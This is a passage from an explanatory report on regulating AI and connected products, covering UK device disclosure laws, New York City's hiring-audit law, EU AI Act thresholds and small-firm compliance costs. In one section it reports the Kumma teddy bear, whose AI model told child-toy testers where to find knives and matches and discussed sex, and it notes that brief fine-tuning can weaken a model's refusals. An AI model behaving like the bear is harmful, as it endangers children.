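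While the code was voluntary, the share of makers with a policy rose from 9.7 per cent in 2018 to 27.1 per cent in 2022, or about 4 percentage points a year. It fell to 24.0 per cent in 2023, when the researchers widened their sample. It rose to 35.6 per cent in 2024, the year the law took effect, and to 40.5 per cent in 2025.

The content of the new policies is better evidence of the law's effect than the timing. The UK law requires makers to say when they will acknowledge a report and send updates on it. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of makers whose policy gave some timeline rose from 42 to 97, while the number with a policy but no timeline went from 65 to 66 (Neve and Rogers, 2024, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*). Almost all the net growth was therefore in policies that gave a timeline, which a general trend toward better security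 would not easily explain.

The researchers also checked popular brands in shops in three regions, only one of which had the law.

| Popular brands with a policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK shops | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| European shops | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US shops | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

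(The 2025 figures come from the shop-by-shop counts of Panesar and colleagues, whose text swaps the European and American totals.)

UK and European shops started at the same level. In the law's first year, UK shops gained 17 percentage points and European shops gained 5, as expected if the law worked. But the samples are so small that a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between those gains, calculated from the counts, runs from about minus 12 points to plus 37.

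A year later, the other regions had gained more than the UK. This isn't necessarily evidence against the law, because a maker that writes a policy for its British customers usually posts it on a website that everyone can read. European makers were also preparing for a similar EU law. And in 2025 the researchers counted at most 15 brands per shop, compared with 29 at Walmart the year before, so they probably left out some obscure ones.

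A published policy is useful only if someone reads the reports that come in. Panesar and colleagues found that new adopters often put their policy where researchers may not find it, such as the legal section of the website. They believe that the barbecue maker Weber adopted its policy because of such laws. Weber answered only 33 per cent of reports within the times recommended by the service that handles them, and the fitness company Peloton answered 11 per cent. Tefal printed a link to its policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link led to an error page. The law seems to have increased uptake of this item considerably, without ensuring that researchers can find the policies or that makers answer reports in time.

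The smallest and newest makers lag behind. Of 68 makers that the researchers added in 2025, only 16 had a policy. Among makers of devices for businesses, 44 of 48 had one, even though the UK law covers consumer products. This may be because those makers are larger, but business customers can also ask about security before they buy. Small AI companies may face the same questions if they sell to other businesses, but probably not if they sell an app to the public.

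### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

New York City has a law specifically about AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

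For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (about 3 per cent).

The students could not tell which employers the law covered, so those percentages may not reflect a failure of compliance. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The city lets employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, so two employers using identical software can have different duties depending on how each describes its own decisions.

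The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may have done nothing wrong, because it uses no such tool or because it sent candidates the notice by email or post, which the law allows. It may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool isn't covered. It is probably in breach if it has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit but considers publishing it riskier than a fine. Or the documents may be online somewhere the students didn't find them. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell from a missing document whether the employer has complied.

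The students' count doesn't show how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so the compliance rate is unknown. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9 per cent. Surveys suggest that AI tools are common in hiring, so the true rate is probably closer to 9 per cent.

The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a good reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to it, because publishing the audit could help someone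 sue under other laws that, unlike Local Law 144, forbid biased tools.

The city hardly checked these decisions. Its consumer and worker protection agency waited for complaints, and the researchers knew of none by the time they published. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the agency.

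The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells clients to expect the agency to enforce more aggressively, with more money and staff under a new commissioner. This forecast covers the agency's work in general, and hiring tools may or may not be a priority.

The UK device law and Local Law 144 both threaten penalties, but outsiders can check compliance more easily under the device law. Anyone can see that a company sells an internet-connected camera and then look for its policy. With Local Law 144, nobody outside an employer can tell how much weight it gives to a score. Most items on AI checklists are closer to Local Law 144 in this respect. A regulator could scan the internet for model endpoints that don't require a key, but to learn whether a team had tested its fine-tuned model, it would have to know that the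 team had fine-tuned one and then demand records.

### The bear that lost its model

A supplier can act much faster than a city agency. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG published its tests of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. The bear had told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in detail. Within days, OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for breaking its rules. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit. It put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review, testing and stronger safeguards.

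OpenAI's rules had applied to FoloToy from the start but had not kept the bear out of the shops. The company changed its behaviour because of a published test, followed by the loss of the service its product depended on. This fits the trials in which people used a checklist while someone followed up and stopped when the follow-up ended. But the case shows only that the maker reacted. FoloToy's description of its own week of testing is weak evidence that the toy became safe, and one well-publicised suspension doesn't show how many similar products a host never notices.

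The host's power to suspend companies also has limits. The host sees the traffic, but it has to spot a problem among millions of conversations, and in this case a consumer group drew attention to it. A suspended company may be able to move to another host with looser rules. Small firms also have a fair complaint, since a host can shut down their whole product overnight, and they could lose their customers before anyone corrects a mistaken suspension.

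If FoloToy had run an open-weight model on its own server, nobody could have switched it off in this way. The model's maker might have objected that the bear broke the licence, but only after learning which model the bear used, and licence terms often disappear between model and application. Other companies could still have applied pressure. A shop can stop selling a toy, and a cloud company can close the account that the server runs on. But these companies don't see the conversations, so they depend even more on someone else's tests. Fewer companies can put this kind of pressure on a team that runs a chatbot on a computer in its office and sells it through its own website.

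### Should the law bind those who modify models?

Governments can still intervene where no supplier can. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether they should. It considers people who change someone else's model by fine-tuning or by scaffolding (building software around the model that extends what it can do). This includes the two founders with the customer-support assistant, who fine-tuned their model, but not people who use a model as it is.

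The main argument for regulating downstream developers directly is that they can undo what the law requires of the original maker. A government can require a large company to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but this achieves little if a downstream developer removes the refusals, on purpose or by accident. The original maker also can't foresee every modification. And if the law applies only to the original maker, a regulator may have no power to act against a dangerous modified model.

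The objections are mostly practical. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and their number is growing. One set of rules would hardly suit them all, and no regulator could inspect more than a few. Many developers also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes affected it, so a duty to assess risks would be of little use to them.

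Governments could instead require the original makers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. This puts the work on companies with money and specialists. It suits hosted models, where the host controls the fine-tuning service. The maker of an open-weight model has to either build in hard-to-remove safeguards before release or withhold the model. Williams and colleagues warn that such rules could make the original makers too restrictive. Small deployers would then lose models they can now download for free.

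A third possibility is to pass no new rules, clarify when a downstream developer is liable for harm under existing law, and publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance, together with rules for the original makers that cover modification. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for the most severe dangers, which few small teams could create. The voluntary guidance is the weak part for everyday harms, such as a support assistant that reveals addresses. Under the UK's voluntary device code, nearly three-quarters of makers still had no disclosure policy after four years.

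### What compliance costs a firm of two

Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden small firms disproportionately. This happens because much of the work doesn't shrink with the company. Suppose a law requires ten working days a year of reading, testing and record-keeping. Two founders who each work 220 days a year would spend 2.3 per cent of their company's working time on it. A firm with 1,000 employees would spend less than 0.005 per cent.

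Finding out what the law requires can be a large part of that work. Panesar and colleagues asked several experts, some of whom had helped write the technical standards, what the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require on vulnerability disclosure. The experts disagreed, and the draft standard was hard to find. Two founders without a lawyer would probably give up or pay a consultant.

There is little sign so far that the UK device law drove makers out of business. Panesar and colleagues removed 35 companies from their 2025 list because they had closed, left the market or lost their websites, and added 68 new ones. That count doesn't include companies that the rules deterred from starting. Publishing a contact address is also much cheaper than an independent audit of an AI system.

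A contract requirement has an advantage over a law for a small firm because the cost comes with a customer. A firm that finds Cyber Essentials too expensive for a particular contract can turn down the contract, whereas a law applies before the firm's first sale. Lawmakers can exempt the smallest firms, but a firm's size is a poor guide to how much harm its software can do, because two people can run an assistant used by a million customers. The number of users, or the kind of decision the system makes, would be a better guide to who should have to test.

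### One-third of the original training

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, though this threshold is only indicative.

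If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead, which is one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's highest category.

The two founders' fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If the original maker trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, about 500,000 times the 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to fine-tune the model on 10 million tokens of customer messages.

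Williams and colleagues report that, even before the guidelines appeared, the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be covered. The Commission has also kept the option of changing the threshold. A developer whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document the modification, including any new training data, but not the whole original model. If the original model poses systemic risk, the developer has heavier duties, such as evaluating the new version for serious dangers.

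The threshold spares small firms much paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of lost safety, since even a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore don't require the founders to test whether their model's refusals have weakened.

Other EU laws may affect them sooner. If they have European customers, the General Data Protection Regulation already covers the names and addresses in their training messages, so they also have a legal reason to remove personal details. From August 2026, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 also requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and devices sold in the EU, including connected toys. Since September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and its remaining duties apply from December 2027.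 A company that sells a talking bear in Europe will then have to meet security requirements whether the bear's model runs on OpenAI's servers or inside the toy. Those requirements cover attacks on the bear but not what it says to a child.
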